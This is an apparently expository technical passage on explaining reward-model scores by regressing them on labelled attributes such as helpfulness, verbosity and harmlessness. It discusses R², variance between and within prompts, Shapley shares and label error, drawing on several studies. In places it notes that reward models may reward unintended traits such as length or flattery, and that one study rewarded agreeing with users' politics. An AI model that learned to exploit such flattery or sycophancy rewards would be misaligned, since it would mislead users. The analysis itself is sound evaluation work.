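Both weights are smaller than the corresponding correlations. Helpful responses in this sample tend to be verbose, so verbosity accounts for 0.5 × 0.267 = 0.133 of the 0.6 correlation between reward and helpfulness. The remaining 0.467 is the weight of helpfulness among equally verbose responses.

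Now take one response with a helpfulness of +1, a verbosity of +2 and a reward score of 1.4, all in standard deviations from the mean. Its decomposition is:

| Part of the score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of helpfulness | 0.467 × 1 | 0.467 |
| Contribution of verbosity | 0.267 × 2 | 0.533 |
| Fitted score | 0.467 + 0.533 | 1.000 |
| Residual | 1.4 − 1.000 | 0.400 |

Verbosity contributes more to this score than helpfulness does because the response is unusually wordy, even though verbosity's weight is only slightly more than half that of helpfulness. The decomposition does not establish that shortening the response would lower its score by the amount shown, because verbosity's weight may not reflect a causal effect on the score.

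Standardized weights also shrink when more of the score is unexplained. Suppose another reward model has the same raw weights, but more variation unrelated to either attribute doubles the standard deviation of its scores. Its standardized weights would be 0.233 for helpfulness and 0.133 for verbosity. Helpfulness still has 1.75 times the weight of verbosity, so the ratio is better than the individual weights for comparing the attributes' relative importance across the two models. Hoffman (1960) similarly noted in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* that standardized weights are not directly comparable between human judges when the cues predict some judges' verdicts better than others'.

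### Feature imprints before and after training

The SEAL paper by Revel and colleagues, from August 2024, is an early application of these regressions to trained reward models. It examines two small models from the open-source OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. Both were trained on answers to web questions, summaries of online posts, and synthetic instructions, and the later model was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. If the two training runs were otherwise alike, differences between the models' attribute weights show what the additional data changed.

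GPT-4 Turbo labeled the 19 features, mostly by answering yes-or-no questions about the last response. The researchers separate the two features that the developers wanted to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness, from the 17 that the reward model might have learned to reward by accident. They call a feature's weight in the regression its "feature imprint".

Before interpreting the weights, they removed features that the others nearly duplicate. Their measure, the variance inflation factor, is

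VIFₖ = 1 / (1 − R²ₖ),

where R²ₖ is the share of the variation in feature k that the other features explain. They dropped features with a factor above 5, which corresponds to an R²ₖ above 0.8. This filter is lenient. A feature that is 75% predictable from the others has a factor of 4 and stays in, although the overlap doubles the standard error of its weight.

The paper lists weights for 15 features. The last column below averages the percentages for the responses people chose and those they rejected.

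| Feature | Weight before training on Anthropic's data | Weight after | Share of texts with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | 92% |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | 74% |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Positive sentiment (three levels) | 0.59 | 0.77 | n/a |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Quality of the user's vocabulary | 0.26 | 0.21 | 99% |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 | 95% |
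| Manipulative | −0.17 | −0.18 | 1% |
| Discriminatory | −0.02 | −0.21 | 2% |
| Contains an insult | 0.11 | −0.24 | 0.8% |
| Creative | −0.31 | −0.38 | 4% |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | 84% |
| Claims to be human or to have feelings | −0.92 | −0.61 | 4% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.20 | −0.62 | 0.5% |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.9% |

Training on Anthropic's data changed the signs of several weights in the way the data's collectors would have wanted. The weights on harmlessness and refusal went from negative to positive, and the weight on privacy breaches went from positive to negative. Eloquence had the largest weight before this training but ranked below harmlessness and helpfulness afterwards.

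These raw weights come from two models, so comparing them depends on the scale of each model's scores. The scores ranged from −6.9 to 7.1 before the additional training and from −8.5 to 6.2 after it. The ranges have similar widths, 14.0 and 14.7 points, although standard deviations would be a better basis for comparison. A difference in scale can't explain the reversals, because rescaling doesn't change a weight's sign. It could explain the fall in eloquence's weight only if the later model's scores were a little over half as spread out as the earlier model's.

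The raw weights also give a misleading order of importance. A breach of privacy has a larger weight than eloquence, ignoring the sign, but fewer than 1% of texts contain one. A yes-or-no feature present in a share p of texts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.09 for breaches of privacy and 0.46 for eloquence. One standard deviation corresponds to 0.10 points of reward for breaches of privacy and 0.37 for eloquence. Eloquence therefore accounts for more of the differences among typical responses, although a breach of privacy lowers the reward by a larger amount when it occurs.

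Some weights are hard to interpret as preferences. The later model appears to penalize coherence and honesty, but these weights apply to comparisons between responses that are equal in helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, and responses with these qualities are usually coherent as well. The weight for the quality of the user's vocabulary is positive and statistically significant, even though this label should seldom differ within a pair. The two texts are mostly identical up to the last response. Where the label does differ, GPT-4 Turbo probably judged the same user differently because of the assistant's reply. The significant weight therefore suggests that errors in the labels can produce apparent preferences.

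Revel and colleagues ran a second regression to find out which texts changed the model. They treated the scores of the chosen and rejected responses as the coordinates of a point, measured the angle by which training rotated that point around the origin, and regressed the angle on the features of each response. The angle was associated with harmlessness in both responses, but with helpfulness only in the rejected one. This measure is less reliable than the feature imprints because it depends on prompt offsets. If both scores in a pair fall by 3, from 2 and 1 to −1 and −2, the chosen response still leads by one point, but the angle is 143 degrees.

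The yes-or-no labels limit what the feature imprints can show. A mildly rude reply and instructions for a violent crime can both count as harmful, so the weight of 2.09 averages over offences of very different severity. The researchers first tried scales such as 1 to 3 but found that the language model used them inconsistently. Coarse labels also produce many ties. In 73% of pairs, the two responses had identical labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so only the remaining 43,000 or so pairs give direct evidence for those two weights.

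The researchers had two smaller language models relabel 1% of the data. These models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness and coherence, but their labels for eloquence and sentiment were in some cases uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. It is therefore uncertain what the weight on eloquence reflects. It could partly reflect length, which was not among the 19 features.

The paper reports standard errors but no R², which would measure how much of the variation in scores the features explain. The weight for harmlessness is precise, with a standard error of 0.014, but in a sample of hundreds of thousands of texts, even features that explain very little would have precise weights.

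### Origins in research on human judgement

Decades before reward models existed, psychologists regressed people's judgements on the information those people were given. Hoffman traces the proposal to Egon Brunswik in 1947 and Kenneth Hammond in 1955. US Air Force researchers used the method and called it policy capturing, where a "policy" is the rule a rater appears to follow. A 1968 paper by Ray Christal, quoted by the Brunswik Society (2022), credits Joe Ward with the idea of using least squares to capture a single rater's policy. Chen and colleagues place their study of PRISM ratings in the same tradition.

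Hoffman wanted to describe how clinicians combine test scores and symptoms into a judgement. In one of his examples, judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from profiles with nine pieces of information each, then judged the same profiles again several days later. For one judge, the fitted weighted sum correlated at 0.948 with the judgements, higher than the judge's consistency of 0.876 between the two occasions. For another, the correlation was 0.829 and the consistency was 0.836.

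The weights can reveal errors that the judges do not notice. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, reanalysed data from 1959 in which clinical psychologists had used scores on a personality questionnaire to judge how disturbed psychiatric patients were. He fitted one regression to the psychologists' judgements and another to the patients' actual diagnoses, and found that the psychologists had given too much weight to signs of pathology relative to other information. A developer can check a reward model in the same way, by regressing its scores and a trusted measure of quality on the same attributes and comparing the weights.

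Hoffman warned, however, that even a regression that predicted someone's judgements perfectly would not reveal the process behind them. He called this kind of model "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so the chemical formula is correct for both but does not describe how either is built. Similarly, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) give the same result whenever the sum is positive, so no set of judgements in those cases could show which calculation the judge performed.

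A model can predict a judge's ratings well without showing how the judge made them. In one of Hoffman's cases, a counselling psychologist judged people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said that he looked for patterns, and that he considered some scales in pairs and ignored them unless both were extreme. Hoffman built a model with these features, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the psychologist's judgements. A plain weighted sum reached 0.91. The psychologist may have been wrong about his method, or the weighted sum may have approximated a more complicated one. Hoffman cautioned against generalizing from a single judge.

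A regression can even give weight to information that the judge never had. Hoffman gives an example of two cues with a correlation of 0.707. The first has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgements and the second has a correlation of 0. The standardized weights are 0.8 and −0.566. The second cue would get this large negative weight even if the judge had never seen it, because it helps remove the part of the first cue that is unrelated to the judgements.

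This caution applies more strongly to reward models. Hoffman gave his judges only the numbers on each profile, so he knew all the information they could have used. A reward model processes the full text, and the attribute labels are a summary that someone else adds later. A positive weight on correctness may arise because the model detects errors, or because correct responses more often contain specific names and dates that the model rewards.

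The difference between reproducing scores and describing the process that produces them matters most when responses change. Suppose a reward model's scores rise with response length up to 300 words and then level off. If few responses in the sample are longer than 300 words, a constant weight on length will fit the scores well. A developer who relied on that weight would expect a policy to keep gaining reward by writing up to 1,000 words, but the last 700 would add nothing to the score.

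## How much of the score's variation attributes explain

A set of attribute weights may explain most of the variation in a reward model's scores or hardly any of it. The share explained, R², depends on which responses the analyst uses to test the weights and how the analyst treats differences between prompts.

### Testing on held-out prompts

The R² that a regression program reports is usually too high, because least squares fits the weights to chance patterns in the sample as well as to real ones. If k attributes are unrelated to the reward, their R² in a sample of n responses averages k/(n − 1) instead of 0. Among 1,000 responses, five irrelevant attributes would explain about 0.5% of the variance on average, and 500 would explain about half.

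To avoid this, the analyst fits the weights on some prompts and tests them on others. A common method divides the prompts into five groups, fits the weights on four of them, predicts the scores in the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test set. Then

R² = 1 − Σ (r − r̂)² / Σ (r − r̄)²,

where r̂ is the predicted score and r̄ is the average score. This version of R² can be negative, which means that the predictions are worse than simply using the average. All responses to a prompt must go into the same group. They share a subject and a prompt offset, so a flexible model fitted on one of them could partly predict the others without having found anything that generalizes to new prompts.

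A regression can explain much more of the variance in reward on the prompts used to fit it than on held-out prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted the average reward for each HelpSteer2 prompt from a text embedding of the prompt. The embedding explained 38% to 53% of the variance in these averages on the prompts used for fitting, but only 7% to 31% on held-out prompts. For three pairwise-trained reward models, they also used a language model's last hidden state instead of the embedding, which explained 69% to 79% of the variance on the fitting prompts and 11% to 40% on held-out prompts. The drop is far smaller for a regression on five attributes and a thousand responses, but it could be as large as these for a regression on hundreds of discovered features.

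### Explained variance within and between prompts

The variance of the scores has two parts: the variation of responses around their prompt's average, and the variation of these averages from prompt to prompt. The residuals divide in the same way, so the analyst can compute a separate R² for each part:

R²_within = 1 − (within-prompt variance of the residuals) / (within-prompt variance of the scores)

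R²_between = 1 − (between-prompt variance of the residuals) / (between-prompt variance of the scores).

If s is the share of the score variance that lies between prompts, the pooled figure is a weighted average of the two:

R²_pooled = s × R²_between + (1 − s) × R²_within.

Prompt offsets can change s and R²_between by any amount. Suppose the scores have a within-prompt variance of 1, the attributes explain 60% of it, and training adds prompt offsets with a variance of 3. If the offsets are unrelated to the attributes, the pooled R² is at most 0.6/4, or 0.15. If they rise and fall with each prompt's average attribute values exactly as the weights predict, the pooled R² is 3.6/4, or 0.90. The reward model ranks the responses to every prompt identically in the two cases, and R²_within is 0.60 in both. R²_within is therefore the relevant figure for reinforcement learning or for choosing the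 best of several responses to one prompt. A developer who selects data across prompts also needs R²_between.

A regression with a separate baseline for each prompt can also produce a misleading R², because many programs include the variance explained by the baselines. With two responses per prompt, the baselines alone would explain about half the variance of random scores. To avoid this, the analyst can subtract each prompt's average from the scores and labels and compute R² on what remains. This also works for held-out prompts, which have no fitted baseline.

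Estimates of s need a similar correction because prompt averages differ somewhat by chance even when the prompts have no effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use the intraclass correlation, which removes the variation expected by chance. This estimate can be slightly negative when the true share is close to zero.

### Explained variance and the order of pairs

Another way to assess a decomposition is to count the pairs in which the fitted score and the reward score favour the same response. This measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores, whereas R² depends heavily on the largest gaps.

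Two invented examples show how much the share of variation explained can differ from the share of pairs ordered correctly. In the first, four pairs have reward gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and in each pair the preferred response has one more unit of the attribute. The best-fitting weight is 3, which gives a fitted gap of 3 for every pair. The attribute predicts all four orders correctly but explains only 43% of the variation in the gaps. In the second example, the reward gaps are 10, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, and the attribute gaps are 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The fitted weight is almost exactly 1, and the attribute explains 99.9% of the variation but predicts the wrong order for three of the four pairs.

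Real gaps are usually less extreme. If the reward gaps and the fitted gaps follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the share of pairs with matching order is

1/2 + arcsin(√R²) / π,

where R² is the within-prompt figure. An R² of 0.10 corresponds to 60% of pairs, 0.35 to 70%, 0.50 to 75%, and 0.90 to 90%. Attributes that predict the order of 70% of pairs could therefore leave about two-thirds of the within-prompt variance unexplained.

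Pooling variance across prompts widens the gap between R² and pairwise agreement with raters. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski related reward scores to a single attribute, rated helpfulness. For the reward model URM, the pooled R² was 0.36, and the scores matched the raters' ordering in about 74% of the pairs with different ratings. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the pooled R² was only 0.20, but agreement was slightly higher, at 77%. One likely reason is that 53% of the variance in Skywork's scores lies between prompts, compared with 34% for URM, and rated helpfulness hardly varies between prompts in this dataset.

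### Dividing the explained part among attributes

Once the total is known, an analyst may want to know how much of it each attribute accounts for. In the running example, reward has a correlation of 0.6 with helpfulness and 0.5 with verbosity, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. With standardized variables, R² is the sum of each weight times the attribute's correlation with reward:

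R² = 0.467 × 0.6 + 0.267 × 0.5 = 0.413.

On its own, helpfulness would explain 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance, and verbosity would explain 0.5² = 0.25. These sum to 0.61, which exceeds the total because some of the variation counts twice. The part that is unique to an attribute is the amount by which R² falls when the analyst removes that attribute:

- unique to helpfulness: 0.413 − 0.250 = 0.163;
- unique to verbosity: 0.413 − 0.360 = 0.053;
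- shared: 0.413 − 0.163 − 0.053 = 0.197.

Nearly half of the explained variance is shared, so either attribute could account for it. Shapley shares, from cooperative game theory, divide this part by averaging the increase in R² from each attribute over every order in which the attributes can be added. Helpfulness adds 0.360 if it comes first and 0.163 if it comes second, so its Shapley share is 0.262. Verbosity adds 0.250 if it comes first and 0.053 if it comes second, so its share is 0.152. With two attributes, this method splits the shared part equally.

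Other divisions also sum to 0.413, apart from rounding:

| Rule for dividing the explained variance | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gets all of the shared part | 0.360 | 0.053 |
| Verbosity gets all of the shared part | 0.163 | 0.250 |
| Shapley shares | 0.262 | 0.152 |
| Weight times correlation with reward | 0.280 | 0.133 |

The data cannot show which row is correct, because different causal explanations can produce the same three correlations. Thorough answers may be more helpful and need more words, which would make verbosity partly a by-product of helpfulness and justify the first row. Or raters may judge a response more helpful because it is long, which would favour the second. Shapley shares are the only division that meets a certain set of fairness conditions, such as giving equal credit to attributes that play identical roles. But these conditions are rules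 for allocating credit and provide no evidence about how the reward model works.

Shapley shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. If the analyst adds an exact copy of helpfulness under another name, the total R² stays at 0.413, but verbosity's share falls from 0.152 to 0.119, and the two copies have a combined share of 0.294. This could happen with Nvidia's ratings, where helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same variable.

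The shared part can even be negative. In Hoffman's example of two cues with a correlation of 0.707, the first cue alone explains 0.16 of the variance in the judgements, the second alone explains none, and together they explain 0.32. The unique parts are therefore 0.32 and 0.16, and the shared part is −0.16, which a pie chart cannot show. Reporting the unique and shared parts separately reveals such cases, but the number of shared parts quickly becomes unmanageable with many attributes.

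### Six reward models and five human ratings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of variance in their six reward models' scores that Nvidia's human ratings explain. Two Skywork models and one from the Tulu 3 project learned from pairwise preferences. The other three, ArmoRM, URM and DPA-Mistral, learned from ratings and have a separate output for each attribute, so the researchers used only the helpfulness output. The responses came from the validation sets of HelpSteer2 (519 prompts with two responses each) and HelpSteer (378 prompts with four responses each).

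For each model and dataset, the researchers regressed the scores on all five ratings, then compared the variance before and after subtracting the fitted values. On HelpSteer2, the five ratings explained 31% to 42% of the within-prompt variance and 6% to 33% of the between-prompt variance. On HelpSteer, they explained 23% to 46% of the within-prompt variance and 20% to 46% of the between-prompt variance.

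The table gives the results for three of the models. The last column combines the two explained shares using the weighted average above.

| Reward model | Dataset | Share of variance between prompts | Explained between prompts | Explained within prompts | Explained overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | HelpSteer2 | 53% | 12% | 39% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | HelpSteer | 56% | 23% | 27% | 25% |
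| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | HelpSteer2 | 45% | 6% | 38% | 24% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | HelpSteer | 65% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| DPA-Mistral | HelpSteer2 | 57% | 28% | 31% | 29% |
| DPA-Mistral | HelpSteer | 45% | 46% | 43% | 44% |

Within prompts, the ratings explain 39% of the variation in Skywork-Reward-V2's scores on HelpSteer2 but only 27% on HelpSteer. The overall figure is still 25% on both datasets because the ratings explain more of the between-prompt variation on HelpSteer than on HelpSteer2.

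These percentages probably overstate what distinct attributes explain. One of the five ratings is helpfulness, which is close to a judgement of overall quality. Some of the models also trained on the same datasets. ArmoRM and DPA-Mistral trained on HelpSteer ratings, and on that dataset the five ratings explain more than 40% of the variance in their scores, both within and between prompts. For the other four models, the ratings explain no more than 32% between prompts. URM trained on HelpSteer2, where it has the highest figures of the six. A model's explained variance may therefore be high partly because it learned to predict these particular ratings.

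#### Why the ratings explain less between prompts

An attribute that hardly differs between prompts cannot explain why prompts differ in average score. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share of variance is −1% for rated helpfulness, 0% for correctness, 4% for verbosity and 12% for coherence. Only complexity, at 63%, varies much between prompts. In HelpSteer's training set, the shares for all five ratings range from 24% for helpfulness to 68% for complexity. This is consistent with the higher between-prompt figures on that dataset, although the two datasets also differ in their responses, raters and rating procedures.

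The share of variation that lies between prompts is larger for reward scores than for human helpfulness ratings. Among the six models on HelpSteer2, this share ranges from 34% for URM to 64% for the Tulu 3 model. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found shares of 45% to 65% for 18 reward models and language-model judges, compared with 26% for the human ratings. Part of this gap comes from rater error, which adds to the variation within prompts. Correcting for it raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on the assumed reliability. Only the lowest assumed reliability brings it into the models' range.

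The between-prompt share appears to depend on the training method. The researchers trained small models from the same base on HelpSteer2 preference pairs, using either the Bradley–Terry loss or regression on the ratings of the same responses. On HelpSteer, the share was 60% to 76% across five Bradley–Terry runs and 42% to 48% across five regression runs. A lower share under regression would be expected if regression constrains the offsets, but the researchers also tuned the other training settings separately for each method. On HelpSteer2, the share ranged from 34% to 56% across the five Bradley–Terry runs, even though they differed only in their random seed. The pattern is less consistent among the six released models, where DPA-Mistral learned from ratings but has a larger share on HelpSteer2 than either Skywork model.

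A large between-prompt share of the variance need not come from the prompt itself. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one generic instruction but kept the responses, the between-prompt share on HelpSteer2 was still 44% to 59%. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so they can receive similar scores even when the model does not see the prompt. The replacement did change which prompts had high or low average scores, but by different amounts for different models. The averages before and after had a correlation of 0.81 for the Tulu 3 model and 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. Paraphrasing the prompts had little effect. Across three paraphrases of each prompt, differences in a response's score made up 1% to 5% of the total variance for six of the seven models tested and at most 5% for the seventh.

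#### Length and text embeddings

On HelpSteer, the logarithm of response length alone explains little of the within-prompt variance, at most 12% for any of the six models. For DPA-Mistral, subtracting the fitted effect of length removes 12% of the within-prompt variance but increases the between-prompt variance by 5%. The pooled regression has only one weight for length, and the weight that fits differences between responses to the same prompt worsens the fit across prompts.

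The ratings may explain so little because the relationship is not linear or because five attributes are too few. To test more flexible alternatives, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted the rewards from two text embeddings of the response, plus simple text features and a topic category. They used four methods: ridge regression (a linear method that keeps the weights small), its non-linear "kernel" version, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. On held-out prompts, these explained 7% to 35% of the total variance. The five ratings alone explain a similar amount overall.

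The embeddings mostly explain differences between prompts. For URM on HelpSteer2, they accounted for 14% of the between-prompt variance but only 1% of the within-prompt variance. The five ratings accounted for 42% of the within-prompt variance. This makes sense because an embedding mainly represents what a text is about, and two answers to the same question are about the same thing. The reward could still depend non-linearly on the right attributes. The experiment did not test whether a non-linear function of the ratings would do better, because the flexible methods received embeddings instead of the ratings.

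### Why figures from different samples cannot be ranked

Other published values of R² range from 0.05 to 0.80, but the regressions predict different outcomes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a regression with an R² of 0.80 that predicts how similar two reward models' scores are from their base models and their rankings on the benchmark RewardBench. It does not explain any model's scores in terms of attributes of the responses.

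#### Human helpfulness explained by four other ratings

In the *HelpSteer* regression, four ratings explain 73.0% of the variation, about twice the share of within-prompt variation in reward scores that the five ratings typically explain. But that regression predicts rated helpfulness, not a reward score. The same person also supplied all the ratings of a response, so a halo effect or any other shared error raises the figure.

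Correctness accounts for almost all of the 73% of variance that the four attributes explain together. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525, so on its own it explains 0.8525², or 72.7%. The other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence alone would explain 40%, but nearly all of this overlaps with correctness.

#### Simulated user satisfaction

Eshuijs and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, to predict simulated users' satisfaction, and used those predictions as rewards. The model served as an LLM judge rather than a reward model trained on preference pairs, so its scores have no arbitrary offsets left by a Bradley–Terry loss. Its average score can still vary between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the same model to judge helpfulness on HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 40% of the variance in its scores.

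The table shows how much of the variation in the reward the harm rating explains, first alone and then with the nine text features added. The last column is calculated from the two columns before it and gives the typical size of the residual.

| Setting | Explained by harm alone | Explained by harm and text features | Standard deviation of reward | Standard deviation of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
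| Political questions | 65% | 70% | 2.73 | 1.50 |
| Advice about risky behaviour | 29% | 48% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Therapy conversations | 5% | 24% | 0.91 | 0.79 |

For political questions, "harm" means agreeing with the user's politics, and the judge's instructions said that the user prefers answers that fit their ideology. The regression therefore mostly shows that the judge followed its instructions. The R² for therapy conversations may be low only because the responses in that setting were safer.

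Political questions have the highest R² and also the largest residuals. Their fitted scores typically miss the reward by 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for therapy conversations. R² is still high because rewards for political questions vary so much that these errors are a small part of the total variation.

The paper reports no test on held-out responses. With ten attributes and about 5,000 responses per setting, ordinary overfitting is unlikely to be large. But the researchers chose the text features after examining the responses whose reward differed most from what they would expect given the harm rating. The features could reflect peculiarities of those responses, so they may improve the fit less on other responses.

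#### The effect of the sample

Even with the same reward model and the same attribute, R² changes with the spread of the attribute. For a single attribute with weight w,

R² = w² × (variance of the attribute) / (w² × (variance of the attribute) + variance of the residuals).

If the weight and the residual variance are both 1, an attribute with a standard deviation of 2 explains 80% of the variance, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 explains 20%. An analyst could raise R² by adding very good and very bad responses to the sample.

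An extreme case is whether a response answers the prompt at all. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired HelpSteer2 responses with random wrong prompts, the average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. In an ordinary sample, every response is paired with its own prompt, so this attribute does not vary and explains none of the variance in scores. Suppose an analyst added an equal number of mismatched responses, whose scores were 3 standard deviations lower on average but equally spread out. The attribute would then explain 69% of the variance, even though the reward model had not changed.

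To compare reward models fairly, an analyst needs to score the same responses with each model, use the same attribute labels, and compute R² within prompts. The comparison of six models on HelpSteer2 comes close to this, although some of the models trained on that dataset. Its samples are too small to rank the models with confidence. The five ratings explain 42% of the within-prompt variance for URM (95% confidence interval 31% to 51%) and 31% for DPA-Mistral (13% to 42%), and the intervals overlap substantially.

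## What the unexplained part may contain

For the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined, the five human ratings left 58% to 69% of the within-prompt variance on HelpSteer2 unexplained. The models may reward something nobody intended, such as flattery. The unexplained part could also come from mistakes in the ratings, or from the assumption that contributions simply add up. Until an analyst has ruled out explanations like the last two, the unexplained part is not evidence of a hidden or harmful preference.

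A reward model's scores for the same text vary only through rounding. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher, so rounding accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) treat 1 − R² as a measure of how inconsistently a human judge uses the available information, but this interpretation does not carry over to reward models. Apart from rounding, their residual must come from the labels, the form of the regression, or something repeatable in how the model processes the text.

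### Errors in the attribute labels

Random errors in the labels lower R² even if the reward depends on nothing but the attributes. With a single attribute, and errors unrelated to anything else,

observed R² = (R² with error-free labels) × (reliability of the labels).

Suppose that correctness, measured without error, would explain 50% of the variance in a model's scores. If one rater's labels have a reliability of 0.48, they will explain 24%. The mean of three such raters has a reliability of 0.73 and will explain 37%, and the mean of six will explain 42%. An analyst can therefore test for label error by collecting repeat labels and checking whether R² rises as more of them are averaged. To estimate the R² that error-free labels would give, the analyst can divide the observed R² by the reliability of the labels, with no such correction for the reward scores.

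With several attributes, a single division does not work, because errors in one label shift credit to attributes correlated with it. Instead, the analyst subtracts the estimated error variance from each attribute's variance and solves for the weights again.

Both versions of the correction assume that labellers make independent errors, so neither accounts for errors that the labellers share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that a single LLM judge left 83% of the variance in human scores for task quality unexplained. A regression on the scores of all the judges in the study still left 55% unexplained, although some of that may be error in the human scores.

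Disagreement among people is also a poor guide to where an LLM judge's labels need checking. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared estimates based on human and LLM ratings of 1,600 summaries. The human and LLM estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37. Their estimates of how hard each summary was to judge, after accounting for its quality, had a correlation of only 0.28. An analyst who relabelled only the responses that divide human raters would probably miss many of the LLM judge's errors.

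### Curved effects and interactions

A reward can depend entirely on named attributes and still fit a weighted sum badly. In an invented example, a reward model gives +1 for answering a harmless request or refusing a harmful one, and −1 otherwise. One request in five is harmful, and half of the responses to each kind of request are refusals. The best-fitting sum gives a weight of −1.2 to refusal and 0 to the harmfulness of the request.

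| Request | Response | Share of sample | Reward | Fitted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answers | 40% | +1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 40% | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmful | Answers | 10% | −1 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Harmful | Refuses | 10% | +1 | −0.6 | +1.6 |

The R² is 0.36, so 64% of the variance is residual, even though two yes-or-no attributes determine the reward completely. An analyst who saw only the weights might conclude that the model discourages refusals. If half of the requests were harmful, both weights would be 0, and so would R². The missing element is an interaction, which means that the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and f be 1 for a refusal, with both 0 otherwise. Adding their product to the regression then reproduces every score:

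r = 1 − 2h − 2f + 4hf.

Prompt baselines would not solve this problem. They absorb the separate effect of h, which is constant within a prompt, but refusal would still have a single weight for all prompts.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines separate errors for these two kinds of failure. The model completeness error is the error that remains when the best possible function of the concepts is used to predict the output. The additivity error measures how far a sum of separate contributions is from the concepts' joint prediction. The paper's concepts come from a network's internal state, but the distinction also applies to attribute labels. In the refusal example, the model completeness error is zero and the whole residual is a failure of additivity.

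To test for nonlinear effects and interactions, the analyst can add squares and products of the attributes, or fit a flexible method such as boosted decision trees to the same labels. The increase in R² on held-out prompts estimates how much of the residual was due to the linear form.

Pairs of responses with identical labels limit how much any such method could explain. If two responses to one prompt have the same value on every attribute but different scores, no function of those labels can explain the gap. Half the average squared gap among these pairs estimates the within-prompt variance that the labels cannot explain. The estimate assumes that such pairs are typical of the sample, and it still includes label error, since responses with identical labels can differ on the attributes themselves.

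*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites work by Brehmer and colleagues, who found that linear models fit people's judgements well and that curved effects and interactions typically account for only a small share of the variance. A reward model is a large non-linear network, so the analyst should check whether the same is true of it. Noisy labels make this check less sensitive. When two attributes are independent and centred on their means, the reliability of their product is the product of their reliabilities, so two labels with a reliability of 0.73 give an interaction term with a reliability of only 0.53.

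### Prompt offsets

A pooled regression leaves prompt offsets in the residual unless they correlate with the attributes. Giving each prompt its own intercept removes them, and the drop in residual variance shows how much of the residual was constant within prompts. On HelpSteer2, subtracting the fitted effects of the five ratings from the reward scores increased the share of variance between prompts by 1 to 10 percentage points for the six models.

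Some of these differences are related to prompt length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set at the median length. All 17 reward models and judges in this comparison gave lower average scores to responses in the half with longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, but human helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the halves. A developer who used these scores to select data across prompts would therefore discard more responses to long prompts than the human ratings justify.

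An intercept removes a constant offset but not a difference in scale. If a model's score gaps are twice as large for coding questions as for creative writing, a single set of weights will be too small for coding and too large for creative writing. Letting the weights vary by prompt type and testing the result on held-out prompts shows whether this difference in scale accounts for part of the residual.

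### Missing attributes

A residual can also come from an attribute left out of the regression, and this is the case that could reveal an unintended preference. The analyst reads the responses with the largest positive and negative residuals and looks for what they have in common. These residuals should come from prompts not used to fit the weights, because an extreme response pulls the fit towards itself. Comparing responses to the same prompt that have similar labels but residuals of opposite sign also helps, because it removes most other differences.

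Many large residuals will be labelling mistakes, so the analyst should relabel these responses first. If the responses that still have large residuals share a property, the analyst should label it in a fresh sample, add it to the full regression and check whether R² rises on held-out prompts. Without a fresh sample, the new attribute could reflect peculiarities of the responses in which the analyst noticed it, as the text features of Eshuijs and colleagues may do. Regressing the old residuals on the new attribute alone would understate its weight if it correlates with attributes already in the regression, because those attributes have absorbed part of its effect.

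A missing attribute may be a legitimate sign of quality. For example, Nvidia's five ratings only indirectly cover whether a response follows a requested format or is in the user's language. Failing to find a missing attribute is weak evidence that none exists, because readers can find only properties that they notice and can put into words.

### Idiosyncratic responses to wording

Some of the residual may follow no describable rule. A reward model can score one sentence slightly higher than another with the same meaning, in a way that does not generalize to other responses. The analyst can measure this by having a language model paraphrase each response several times, checking that the attribute labels have not changed, and scoring the paraphrases. If the residual variance is 0.64 and the scores of paraphrases of the same response have a variance of 0.16, wording accounts for about a quarter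 of the residual variance. Paraphrases from one language model may be similar in style, which would make this an underestimate. If a phrasing raises the score across many responses, it is a missing attribute and belongs in the regression.

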